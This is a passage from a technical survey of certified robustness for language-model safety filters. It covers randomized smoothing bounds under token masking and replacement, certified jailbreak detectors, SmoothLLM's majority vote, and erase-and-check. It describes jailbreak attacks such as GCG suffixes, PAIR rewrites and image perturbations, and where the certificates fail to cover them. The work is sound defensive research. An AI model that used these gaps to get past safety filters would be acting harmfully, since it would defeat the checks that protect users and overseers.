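Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words, so text needs noise that masks or replaces tokens. The size of a change is then the number d of positions at which the original and altered prompts differ. This count covers only substitutions, so inserting a word, which shifts every later token, can count as a change at every later position.

Suppose the defender replaces each token independently with a mask symbol, with probability β. If the noise masks all d changed positions, which happens with probability β^d, nothing in the noisy text reveals whether it came from x or x′. Otherwise at least one of those positions is visible, and the text could have come from only one of the two prompts. The worst function gives the full score to the noisy texts that only x can produce. These have a total probability of 1 − β^d and contribute nothing at x′, so

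g(x′) ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.9 and p_A = 0.99, the bound is 0.89 after one change, 0.52 after six and 0.47 after seven. A majority vote is therefore certified against up to six changed tokens. If β is at most one half, the bound cannot exceed one half after one change, so no majority vote can be certified.

With only p_A available, the proof has to treat any visible changed word as enough for the attacker to succeed. The usual intuition for masking is more optimistic. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to models that rank search results, argues that masking rarely leaves all of an attacker's words visible, and that the few left are usually too weak to fool the classifier, which the proof can't assume.

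Heavy masking also makes a high p_A hard to reach. Chen and colleagues consider a prompt whose harmful meaning disappears once a particular set of K tokens is hidden. The noise hides all K with probability β^K, and a filter that judges by meaning would not flag the masked prompt, so p_A is at most 1 − β^K. Substituting this into the masking formula gives a bound of at most β^d − β^K, which is zero when the attacker can change K tokens. If the harm depends on two tokens, the bound after one change is at most β − β², which never exceeds 0.25. A majority vote could not certify that prompt at any noise level, though a filter with a low threshold might.

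A related method masks a fixed number of words instead of masking each word independently at random. If k of L words stay visible and d words have been changed, the chance that no changed word is visible is C(L−d, k)/C(L, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This chance replaces β^d in the bound. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this form and has the language model fill in the masked words before it classifies the text. This step is part of f, so the proof doesn't change, but p_A can rise. With attackers allowed to change 5% of the words, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than with plain masking on a sentiment test and 26.3% higher on a news-topic test.

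The masking bound tightens if the tester can show that f sometimes gives the wrong label even when the positions in question are visible. The loss is then 1 − β^d, or its fixed-number counterpart, multiplied by the share of those cases in which f is right. Zhang and colleagues note that one earlier method approximates this share by p_A. The true share may be larger, in which case a certificate that relies on the approximation could be false.

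### Replacing tokens at random

The defender can also replace tokens at random instead of masking them, keeping each token with probability 1 − β. In a vocabulary of V tokens, each of the V − 1 other tokens is then chosen as the replacement with probability α = β/(V − 1). Lee and colleagues derived certificates for this kind of noise, and Chen and colleagues adapted them to prompts.

Sorting every possible noisy text is out of the question, but only the d changed positions matter, and many texts have the same ratio. Let i be the number of those positions where the noisy text differs from x, and j the number where it differs from x′. Its probability at those positions is αⁱ(1 − β)^(d−i) starting from x and αʲ(1 − β)^(d−j) starting from x′. The ratio is

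(α/(1 − β))^(j−i)

All texts with the same i and j form one group, which contains C(d, i) × C(i, d−j) × (V − 2)^(i+j−d) combinations of tokens at the changed positions. The sorting argument then applies to a few groups instead of V^d combinations.

When x and x′ differ in one token, the noised prompts fall into three groups, according to the token at that position. In the first, it is the original token, which has probability 1 − β from x and only α from x′. In the second, it is an unrelated token, which is equally likely from either prompt. In the third, it is the attacker's token, which has probability α from x and 1 − β from x′.

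For β = 0.9, p_A = 0.99 and a vocabulary of 100,000, replacement gives a bound of 0.89001 after one change, hardly better than the 0.89 for masking. If the tokens are 27 characters (the letters and a space), the bound rises to 0.971, because with a small alphabet a visible character is much weaker evidence of which text it came from. Chen and colleagues prove that replacement never gives a weaker certificate than masking for the same p_A and β, provided β is at most 1 − 1/V, and that the two certificates converge as the vocabulary grows. In practice p_A may differ between the two methods, because a random word can mislead a filter more than a blank does.

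### Additive and multiplicative bounds

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes smoothing guarantees in a common form, as a limit on the distance between two noise distributions, where the limit depends on p_A. The choice of distance matters most for rare events. Total variation gives an additive bound, which adds a fixed amount to every probability. Adding 0.383, for example, is tolerable for a classifier with a large majority, but when the starting probability is one in a million, the bound is still about 0.383.

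Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, use a multiplicative bound. Differential privacy is a standard for releasing statistics from a database without revealing much about any one record. It requires that changing a record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor e^ε plus a small amount δ. Lecuyer and colleagues treat the pixels of an image as the records. For any set S of outputs of a randomised function A,

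P(A(x′) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(x) ∈ S) + δ

The same inequality holds for the average of a score between 0 and 1, because that average is the integral, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t, and the inequality applies at each threshold. The PixelDP system picks the label with the highest average score. It certifies the label if that average exceeds the sum of e^(2ε) times the runner-up's average and (1 + e^ε)δ. This margin allows for a fall in the top label's score and a rise in the runner-up's. The δ is part of the bound, not a probability that the proof fails. The only failure probability comes from estimating the averages.

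With Laplace noise, a multiplicative bound is much tighter than an additive one when the error probability is small. The noise density falls exponentially with distance, so changing one pixel value by the scale of the noise changes the density by at most a factor of e, with δ = 0. An error probability of one in a million can therefore rise to at most 2.7 in a million. The additive bound for the same noise and change allows it to rise by up to 0.39.

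Gaussian noise needs a positive δ because the ratio of two shifted Gaussian densities grows without limit far from the centre. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues requires noise 5.3 times as large as the attacker's change. An error probability of one in a million can then rise to at most 3.7 in a million. For the same noise, the exact Gaussian bound of Cohen and colleagues gives 2.5 in a million. Their bound also applies when the noise is only as large as the change, and it then gives 87 in a million.

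For text, the two kinds of noise differ sharply. Under masking, some noisy texts are possible from x′ and impossible from x, so no finite factor covers them, and δ must be at least 1 − β^d. Under replacement, every noisy text is possible from both prompts, and each changed token multiplies a probability by at most (1 − β)/α. That factor is about 11,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000 and 2.9 for 27 characters, when β = 0.9. Suppose a filter misses a harmful prompt on one noisy copy in a million. The sorting argument gives these upper bounds on the miss probability after the attacker's changes:

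| Noise, with β = 0.9 | One change | Two changes | Five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking tokens | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Replacing tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.093 |
| Replacing characters, alphabet of 27 | 0.0000029 | 0.0000083 | 0.000076 |

The premise of the last row is very hard to meet, although the row looks like what a safety case would need. The filter would have to recognise a harmful request 999,999 times in a million when nine out of ten characters are random. A filter could do that by flagging nearly everything, but it would then flag harmless requests too. With less noise the text becomes readable, but the factor per changed character grows. At β = 0.1 the factor is 234, and two changes can raise a one-in-a-million chance of a miss to more than 1%.

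## Applying the smoothing guarantee to sampled responses

The smoothing bounds apply to any function that gives each noisy input a score between 0 and 1. A chatbot returns text, often different each time, so its responses first have to be turned into a score.

### From responses to scores

Suppose a system adds smoothing noise to the user's prompt x, gives the noisy prompt z to a language model and returns one sampled response Y. Define the score as

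f(z) = P[the judge labels Y harmless | the model received z]

Here f(x) is the probability that a response sampled for prompt x is harmless. It lies between 0 and 1, so the sorting argument applies unchanged. Sampling noise needs no separate treatment because f already averages over it. The smoothed function g(x) averages f over the smoothing noise, so 1 − g(x) is the harm probability of the whole system. Subtracting a lower bound on g(x′) from 1 therefore gives an upper bound on the harm probability for the changed prompt x′.

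Chen and colleagues call this "Way III" of applying smoothing to language models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reduction for models that take both images and text. The earlier proof for SmoothLLM, a defence that alters characters at random, works in a similar way. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it, the proof combines the model with a judge and averages the judge's verdicts over altered prompts.

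The theorem compares the same function f at two prompts, so f must not depend on which prompt the user sent. The judge can be given the response alone, as in Way III, or the response together with a fixed text such as the original harmful request. The proof fails if the judge is also given the attacker's wording, because it may then label the same response differently for x and x′, as the judge did in the test that *SoK* reports.

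The decoding settings are part of f too, so a certificate computed at one temperature doesn't apply at another. The system must draw fresh noise for each prompt after the user has sent it. The certificate covers only the system with noise, and the same model without noise may have a higher or lower harm probability.

Testers can't observe f(z) directly, but they can bound g(x) without it. If they draw one noisy prompt, sample one response and label it, the label is "harmless" with probability exactly g(x). Repeating this with new noise gives independent labels with the same probability of being harmless, so testers can use the Clopper-Pearson method to compute the lower bound on p_A, the value of g at the original prompt.

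### Why sampling noise is not enough

A language model's output is already random, so one could apply the guarantee without adding noise by treating the response as the noisy input, the judge as f, and the model's response distribution P(y | x) as the noise. The sorting argument would still be valid, but it would require knowing P(y | x′) for every changed prompt x′, or at least a limit on how much it can differ from P(y | x).

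Nobody has such a limit for the response distribution. A defender who chose the smoothing noise can calculate how the noise distribution shifts by counting the changed tokens. But the network determines how the response distribution shifts, and that shift is what the tester wants to find out. In the email example, one rewording multiplied the harm probability by nearly 4,900 (own arithmetic, like the other worked figures in this section). In the tests by Angell and colleagues, the estimate for one request was about two million times as high for its worst rewording as for the original. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, describe model performance in general as "acutely sensitive" to phrasing.

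Someone with access to the next-token scores can compare responses to x with responses to one particular x′. But this tests only one variant at a time, and changing even two tokens of a short prompt gives trillions of variants.

### A majority vote on images

Seferis and colleagues tested the reduction on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model. The attack they defend against leaves a harmful request unchanged and alters the accompanying image until the model complies. They add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, keep the text fixed, and use a second model, Gemma 2 9B, to label each answer as harmful or harmless. If most answers are harmless, the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius around the image within which most would still be harmless. They could not certify one of the four prompts whose results they plot, because the model's answers to it were mostly harmful even before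 any attack.

The vote is a weaker guarantee about any single sampled answer than it may sound. Seferis and colleagues used at most 10,000 noisy images per prompt. If all 10,000 led to harmless answers, the lower bound on p_A at their 99.9% confidence level would be 0.9993, and the radius would be 1.6. At the edge of that radius, a single sampled answer could still be harmful up to half the time. After a change of size 0.5, it could be harmful up to 1.4% of the time. They acknowledge that their smoothed system returns a different kind of output from the original model. It returns a label, while a user wants an answer.

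They also reduce the number of samples. Seferis, in *Scaling Randomized Smoothing to state-of-the-art Vision-Language Models*, puts the usual cost at 100,000 samples per input. The joint paper derives an approximation for the average radius with n samples, as a share of the radius with unlimited samples:

1 − 1.64 z/√n

Here z depends on the confidence level and is about 3.29 at 99.9%. The approximation assumes that p_A is above 0.7 for nearly all inputs. It predicts that 100 samples give 49% of the radius that 10,000 give, and in the experiment they gave about half. Certifying with 100 samples took 2.8 seconds on four A100 GPUs, and certifying with 1,000 took about 38 seconds.

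Halving the radius may be acceptable if the vote takes a hundredth as much computation. But the smaller vote doesn't help with rare harm, because 100 harmless answers only show with 99.9% confidence that the harm probability is below 6.7%, even before anyone changes the image.

Seferis and colleagues also address errors by the judge. Suppose the judge gives the wrong label with the same probability ε in both directions, with ε below one half. If q is the share of answers labelled harmless, the true share is

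p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

Equal error rates pull both shares towards one half, so the labels understate the true majority. When q exceeds one half, it is therefore a safe lower bound on p, even if ε is unknown. But this bound can fail if the error rates differ. If only 40% of answers are harmless, and the judge misses 30% of the harmful ones but never flags a harmless one, it labels 58% of answers harmless. The procedure could then certify a harmless majority when most answers are harmful.

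A tester who knows the share m of harmful responses that the judge misses can correct for uneven errors by dividing the bound on labelled harm by 1 − m, as for a fixed prompt. This m has to hold only for responses to noisy copies of the original input x. Because real harmfulness is a property of the response, the theorem converts a bound on real harm at x into one at x′. An attack whose outputs would fool the judge doesn't invalidate this bound, because the tester never has to judge those outputs.

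A one-in-a-million bound is conceivable for small changes to an image. For a change as large as σ, the same bound would require a harm probability below 4.4 in a billion at the original image, and proving that at 95% confidence would take about 680 million harmless answers. Seferis and colleagues leave adding noise to the words of a prompt for future work, since text has no direct analogue of Gaussian noise.

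### What two changed tokens do to the bound

Under masking, the formula from the previous section becomes

harm(x′) ≤ harm(x) + 1 − β^d

where β is the chance of masking each token and d is the number of tokens the attacker changed. With β = 0.25 and two changes, the added term alone is 0.9375. A system that never gave a harmful response to the original prompt could, as far as this proof goes, give one 93.75% of the time after the change. To keep the added term below one in a million for a single changed token, the system would have to mask all but about one token in a million. It would then be answering blank prompts.

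Random replacement has a multiplicative bound, but the factor can be so large that a very small harm probability does not stay small. As in the previous section, the largest factor per changed token is (1 − β)/α. For β = 0.25 and the 50,257-token vocabulary in Chen and colleagues' experiments, it is 3 × 50,256 = 150,768. Two changes can multiply a small enough harm probability by the square of that, about 23 billion, so 10⁻¹² becomes about 0.023.

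| Noise, with β = 0.25 | Harm at the original prompt | Bound after one change | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹² | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Replacement | 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Replacement | 10⁻¹² | 0.00000015 | 0.023 | 0.44 |

These factors are so large because the noise at x rarely produces the attack. If two particular tokens trigger a harmful answer, random replacement puts both in the right places about once in 40 billion noisy copies, so a tester who draws a million copies will almost certainly never see the attack. When an attacker types the two tokens, there is a 56% chance that both survive the noise. The samples at x contain some information about the attack, but a tester would need tens of billions of them to use it.

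To show with 95% confidence that a prompt's harm probability is at most 10⁻¹², a tester would need about three trillion responses, all harmless. With up to 128 tokens per response, that is up to 383 trillion tokens for one prompt, and the bound after two changes to the prompt would still be 2.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require a harm probability below 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ at the original prompt, which would take about 68 quadrillion harmless responses to show at the same confidence.

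More noise lowers the factor, but not by enough. At β = 0.9 it is still 5,584, even though nine out of ten tokens the assistant reads are random. Even at β = 0.25, a quarter of the tokens in the prompt are wrong, so users would get worse answers to ordinary questions in exchange for the certificate.

No calculation can tighten the bound when the tester knows only p_A and the noise. Chen and colleagues say that certifying responses in this way may remain difficult in practice, and they don't attempt it in their experiments.

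### Certifying a detector instead

Chen and colleagues describe two narrower targets. One, "Way II", takes f to be the chance that the model's first word is not "sure", since many attacks try to force that opening. Meeting the threshold of 1 − 1/V guarantees that some other token is more likely than "sure", so a system that always picks the most likely token won't begin with that word. A system that samples could still begin with "sure" in up to one in V responses, about 20 in a million for V = 50,257. They note that Way II doesn't apply to attacks that aim for a different opening.

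They use "Way I", which certifies a detector that reads the prompt and flags harmful requests. The smoothed detector blocks a prompt if the average share of flagged noisy copies exceeds a threshold τ. The same theorem applies, but a detector needs a much weaker guarantee from it. A response certificate has to keep a tiny harm probability tiny, whereas the detector's average starts near 1 on a harmful prompt and can fall almost to 0, as long as it stays above τ.

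This only works with a very small threshold. At β = 0.1, a perfect detector under masking is guaranteed an average of 0.1 after one change, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three. Chen and colleagues set the threshold τ at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ using harmless prompts from MTBench, a collection of ordinary chat questions. They ran the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. When it flags none of them, the 99% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its false-alarm rate for that prompt is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. They used the same prompts to choose and check the threshold, and they say the result does not establish a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in general.

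For the certificates, they took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and drew a million noisy copies of each. Before classification, a second model tried to repair the noisy text. The detectors were ordinary language models with instructions to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and to choose "safe" when in doubt. The average certified radii, at β = 0.1, were:

| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
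|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Replacing tokens | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Replacing characters | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 |

The last row gives the number of changed characters, and the other two give the number of changed tokens. The best token result with replacement noise is 2.02, for GPT-4o, so the certificate covers about two substituted tokens on average. None of these certificates covers inserted or deleted tokens.

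The radii depend heavily on the threshold. Chen and colleagues recomputed the results for Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o with both kinds of token noise. At τ = 0.01, the average radius dropped from about 1.6 to between 0.8 and 0.9, and at τ = 0.1 it was zero in every configuration. The masking formula explains why, because one change at β = 0.1 leaves at most p_A − 0.9, which can't exceed 0.1.

The number of samples affects the radii less. A tenth as many noisy copies would have given the same average radii, and 10,000 per prompt would have lowered them to about 1.4. Small differences in p_A can still reduce the radius by a whole token. Under masking, a radius of one requires p_A to be at least 0.90005, two requires 0.99005 and three requires 0.99905.

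The 99% confidence applies to each certificate separately, because Chen and colleagues didn't correct for testing 50 prompts. If the errors were independent and each had the full 1% chance, at least one of the 50 bounds on p_A would be wrong 39% of the time. Dividing the 1% among the 50 prompts would correct for this, and for a prompt with every noisy copy flagged, it would lower the bound on p_A only from 0.9999954 to 0.9999915.

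The second set of certificates is for attacks that append text to a request, and its radii are larger. Chen and colleagues append 20 copies of a padding string to the prompt and add noise at β = 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, the average radius is 6.57 for masking and 6.41 for replacement. The radius counts substitutions within the noised region, so it doesn't certify against an arbitrary suffix of six tokens.

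These radii can grow without limit simply because the detector receives less of the input. At β = 1, it receives only the ten protected tokens, so an attacker's changes elsewhere cannot affect it and the radius is infinite. Such a detector would also ignore an addition that makes the request harmless, such as an instruction to refuse it. Chen and colleagues give this example and warn against too much noise.

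### From a detector's threshold to a harm probability

A certificate with τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ applies to the average over all possible noise, and a working filter has to estimate that average for every incoming prompt. If the filter checks only one noisy copy of the prompt, it might flag an attack inside the certified radius just 0.0046% of the time. The bound on the harm probability would then be 99.995%, which is practically vacuous.

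Checking more copies changes this. Suppose the filter blocks a prompt when the detector flags any of n independent noisy copies, and the certificate guarantees an average of at least a. An attack gets through with probability at most

(1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the bound on the probability that the prompt passes the filter falls to 1% with 100,000 copies and to one in a million with 300,000. A blocked prompt produces no harmful response, so the same bound applies to the probability of harm, whatever language model is behind the filter. It holds with the same 99% confidence as the certificate.

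Some prompts require much less computation. Under masking at β = 0.1, a harmful request with p_A = 0.999 is guaranteed an average of 0.009 after two changes, and about 1,500 copies are then enough to reach one in a million. Running that many would be expensive for a chat service, but far more practical than sampling 68 quadrillion responses.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the detector flags one in a million noisy copies of a harmless prompt, a filter that checks 1,500 copies blocks that prompt 0.15% of the time, and one that checks 300,000 copies blocks it 26% of the time. The MTBench calibration doesn't rule out a rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per copy. At that rate, the smaller filter would block the prompt about 7% of the time and the larger one would block it almost always. Still, this is the most promising use of smoothing for the one-in-a-million question, provided that a guarantee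 covering two token substitutions is useful.

### Limits from meaning and from noise

Chen and colleagues derive two upper limits on the radius of a detector. One, which they call the Human Bound, is K − 1, where K is the smallest number of tokens whose removal takes away the harmful meaning of a request. K might be 2 for a request that needs both a harmful action and a target. An attacker who changes K tokens can make the request harmless, and a good detector should let it through, so the label "harmful" can't be correct for every version of the request within K changes.

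They estimated K by hand for the 50 requests, without independent annotators, and the average limit was 2.12 tokens. The radius of 2.02 for GPT-4o is close to that limit, so a better proof could increase the radius only slightly for these short requests.

The limit applies only to a detector that agrees with the human reading throughout the neighbourhood. When GPT-4o repaired the masked text and Llama-3-8B was the detector, the average radius rose to 2.76, above the estimated human limit. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the critical words have changed. A larger radius may therefore mean that the filter flags prompts that are no longer harmful.

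The second limit, the Bayesian Bound, arises because the noise sometimes hides all K critical tokens, so p_A can be at most 1 − β^K. Substituting this maximum into the certificate gives the largest radius possible with that noise and threshold.

Repeating each request up to five times within the same prompt showed how the two limits change with length. At β = 0.25, the Human Bound rose from 2.12 to 14.60, while the Bayesian Bound rose only from 2.10 to 7.96. The certified radius with replacement noise rose from 1.06 to 6.62 and stayed within 1.34 tokens of the Bayesian Bound throughout. Most of the widening gap between the certified radius and the Human Bound therefore comes from the smoothing method and its settings, and little from the detector.

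Chen and colleagues' formula points to a gap caused by the noisy versions of x and x′ hardly overlapping, even as K grows. They attribute the gap instead to noise removing more of the needed information from longer prompts. But as K grows, noise is less likely to hide all the critical tokens, and the cap on p_A gets closer to 1. Under masking, even a perfect detector is guaranteed only β^d after d changes. At β = 0.25, this is below the threshold from the eighth change on, however long the prompt is.

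More noise would increase the overlap but also hide the words the detector needs. For Llama-3-8B with masking, the average radius on the original requests was 1.82 at β = 0.1, 0.94 at β = 0.5 and 0.12 at β = 0.9. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a classifier that is given a random subset of the tokens. A larger subset helps it classify correctly but is more likely to include the attacker's tokens.

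Neither limit applies to certificates for responses. A response should be safe whatever the prompt means, whereas a detector's correct label changes when a request becomes harmless. A model that refused every request, for example, would have a perfect f and an unlimited true radius. The response certificate fails because of the size of the factors above, so better information about f could in principle help.

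### Extra assumptions about the model

Under masking, the function that attains the worst case treats a noisy prompt as safe when an original token is visible at a changed position, and as harmful when one of the attacker's tokens is visible there. Real models presumably don't switch so completely because of a single visible token. Chen and colleagues suggest ruling out such functions with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast f can change with its input.

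For text, the condition could say that changing one token of a noisy prompt moves f by at most L. Now mask the same positions in x and x′. The two noisy copies differ only at changed positions that stay visible, and on average there are (1 − β)d of these. So g can change by at most

L(1 − β)d

This could help a detector a great deal. With L = 0.1, β = 0.25 and two changes, the loss is at most 0.15 instead of 0.9375, so a detector with p_A = 0.95 would keep a majority of at least 0.80. The threshold could then be one half, and the filter could use far fewer noisy copies.

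For rare harm, the condition must be much stricter. To add no more than one in a million to the harm probability after one change, L would have to be at most 1.3 in a million. That assumes no single token can make the model noticeably less safe, which is nearly the claim to be proved. It is also probably false for current models. The worst rewording that Angell and colleagues found raised the estimated harm probability from almost zero to 0.28. If that rewording differed from the original at 50 positions, at least one of the 50 single-token steps between them changed the harm probability by 0.0056 or more. A Lipschitz limit would also need its own proof from the network's internals, and smoothing was attractive mainly because it avoided such proofs.

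Chen and colleagues also propose measuring g at several reference prompts and requiring the worst-case function to match all of the measurements. This needs no assumption about the network, but the sorting solution may no longer work, and each reference prompt needs its own samples. Under masking, measurements at a reference prompt give no information about noisy texts that show a token the prompt doesn't contain. With a vocabulary of 50,257, a 20-token prompt has about a million single-token variants, so a few reference prompts would leave most of the attacker's choices unconstrained.

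A third idea is to add less noise to the words that carry the prompt's meaning. The noise then depends on the prompt, so an attacker who changes the prompt can also change the noise. Chen and colleagues call obtaining tight certificates for such noise an open challenge.

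## Certificates claimed for jailbreak defences

Papers on several jailbreak defences claim much stronger guarantees than smoothing alone gives. These guarantees depend on an added assumption about the attack, for example that changing a few characters will make the attack fail.

### SmoothLLM's majority vote

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) aims to stop attacks that append a machine-generated string of characters to a harmful request. The best-known method, GCG, uses the model's gradients to search for such a suffix. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each copy, and gets one response per copy. A judge then labels each response as harmful or harmless. If more than half are labelled harmful, the system returns one of those; otherwise it returns a harmless one. Returning a harmful response makes more sense given the judge used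 in the paper's GCG tests, which labels every response without a refusal phrase as harmful, so an ordinary question gets answered only if most of its responses receive that label.

Let α be the probability that one altered copy gets a harmless response. The copies are independent, so the number of harmless responses follows a binomial distribution. With ten copies, a five-five tie counts as safe, and the chance of a safe result is

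P(safe) = Σ C(10, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(10−t), summed over t = 5 to 10

If α is 0.8, this gives 0.994. If α is 0.4, it gives 0.37, which is worse than using a single copy. More copies push the results further apart (own arithmetic, like the other worked figures in this section):

| Safety of one copy (α) | Vote of 10 copies | Vote of 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
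| 0.8 | 0.994 | 0.9999995 |

A vote of 50 copies would bring the probability of harm below one in a million if each copy were safe with probability α = 0.8. This takes far less computation than any method in the previous section, but someone has to establish α for an attack that nobody has seen yet.

Robey and colleagues do this with a premise they call k-instability. A suffix is k-unstable if the attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed, and always works when fewer have. Then α is just the probability that the random changes hit the suffix often enough. For a prompt of m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, with M characters selected for replacement,

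α = Σ [C(m_S, i) C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] × P(at least k of i replacements differ from the original), summed over i ≥ k

The bracket is the chance that exactly i of the selected characters lie in the suffix. The other factor accounts for random replacements that match the old character, which happens one time in 100 with Robey and colleagues' 100-character alphabet. They print C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) belongs. With their average lengths for Llama 2 (168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix) and q = 10%, the printed probabilities would add up to 0.000016 instead of 1. This is presumably a slip in the text, since their plots show high success probabilities.

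For those lengths, q = 10% and k = 8, the corrected formula gives α = 0.79, and a vote of ten copies is safe with probability 0.993. At q = 5% only eight characters change, so all eight would have to land in the suffix to break the attack. α drops to 0.009 and the chance of a safe vote to about two in 100 million, and the defender has to choose q without knowing k.

### What k-instability assumes

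The proof treats the model as a fixed function from prompts to responses, and the only randomness comes from the smoothing noise, which alters characters. If the model samples its answers, the premise requires the probability of harm to be exactly zero for every suffix with k or more changes. Untruncated sampling rules this out.

This gap is easy to repair by defining α as the chance of a harmless response over both smoothing noise and sampling noise. The binomial step still works if every copy gets its own independent draw. If sufficiently altered prompts still produced harm 1% of the time, α in the example would fall only from 0.795 to 0.787. The proof has another gap, because its premise keeps the harmful request unchanged while SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. In the example, about seven of the 16 selected characters are in the request, and the proof assumes that changing them makes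 no difference.

A more serious objection is that the premise nearly assumes the conclusion. The guarantee covers every suffix that stops working when a few characters change, but nobody can tell in advance whether the next attack will use one. Robey and colleagues answer this objection by measuring attacks. Without the defence, GCG suffixes succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, an open model, and 51% against Llama 2. Both rates fell below 1% when the defence used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at random. They also attacked a differentiable stand-in for the defence and found the resulting suffixes no stronger than ordinary ones.

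SmoothLLM is much less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. It reduced PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. Changing a few letters of a fluent paragraph rarely changes its meaning, so there is little reason to expect k to be small.

Even against GCG, voting over two altered copies with q = 10% and random replacement let 13.9% of attacks on Vicuna succeed. A two-copy vote fails only when both copies produce a harmful label, so a single altered copy must fail at least that often. Robey and colleagues write that changing 10% of a suffix's characters can reduce the success rate below 1%, but that figure probably comes from votes over more copies.

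The paper also describes a variant that counts the vote as safe unless all N responses are harmful. With ten copies and α = 0.4, this would raise the chance of a safe vote from 0.37 to 0.994. But as printed, the variant then returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt, which is harmful if the attack works. GCG's reported success rates of 0 to 2% suggest that the actual program does something different, but the printed rule has no guarantee.

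### Fitting the premise to known attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how GCG and PAIR attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models decline as more characters change. Success rates fell roughly exponentially and levelled off above zero. They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker premise. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if an altered prompt with at least k changed suffix characters still succeeds with probability at most ε. This gives

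α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k suffix characters change)

Setting ε to zero gives the original premise. The original guarantee overstates the defence's safety because it ignores the attacks that survive, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it overly conservative.

In their worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time against GCG on Llama 2. The fitted attack success rate after k random replacements is 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which drops below 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, they suggest ten copies. The formula then gives α ≥ 0.929 and a safe vote with probability 0.99998. Two copies would give 99.5%, which is already well above the 95% target.

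The step from 0.929 to 0.99998 depends on how failures are spread over attacks. The fitted curve is an average over many attacks, while the binomial formula requires α for the particular attack. Suppose 95% of suffixes always fail after six changes and the other 5% survive any number of changes. The average is still α = 0.929, but the vote does nothing against the suffixes that survive, so the defence succeeds 95% of the time overall. The harm probability is then about 5%, over 2,000 times what the formula gives. An average success curve doesn't show this difference between attacks, but measuring each attack separately would.

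The original theorem holds for any suffix that meets its premise, whoever made it. When ε is estimated from data, the guarantee applies only to attacks like those in the data, on the same model, with the same judge and decoding settings. It is also subject to sampling error. If 25 of 500 altered prompts succeed, the measured rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 7%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra put the fitted value into the formula without allowing for this error. They acknowledge that the decay rates may not carry over to other models and attacks, and their threat model excludes attackers who adjust the suffix to the defence.

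The revised premise can be checked, whereas strict k-instability is already known to be false. An operator can measure ε for each new attack and change k, q or N accordingly. This is a reasonable way to tune the defence, though the resulting number is closer to a forecast than a certificate.

### Why erase-and-check needs no premise about fragility

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a much simpler proof. In its suffix mode, a safety filter checks the prompt and every version made by deleting its last 1 to d tokens. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

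Suppose an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request P. One of the versions has exactly the suffix removed, so it is P itself. If the filter flags P, the system blocks the attack. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of jailbreak defences, give the theorem as an average over harmful requests:

detection rate with any suffix of up to d tokens ≥ the filter's detection rate without a suffix

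The suffix can contain anything, including text optimised against the filter. The defence does not require random noise or knowledge of how fragile the suffix is. If the filter is a sampled language model that flags P with some probability, the system flags the attacked prompt with at least that probability.

If a deterministic filter flags P, the harm probability is exactly zero for P followed by any suffix of up to d tokens, because the language model never receives the prompt. This is the strongest result so far for a single request. With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it covers about 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes and requires 21 filter checks.

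Kumar and colleagues report certified detection rates of 92% and 99% for two filters, averaged over test requests. These rates measure how often each filter recognises harmful text. They don't measure how the language model responds to harmful requests that the filter misses. The theorem gives no protection for requests that the filter always misses. The language model may refuse them anyway, but guaranteeing this requires a separate bound.

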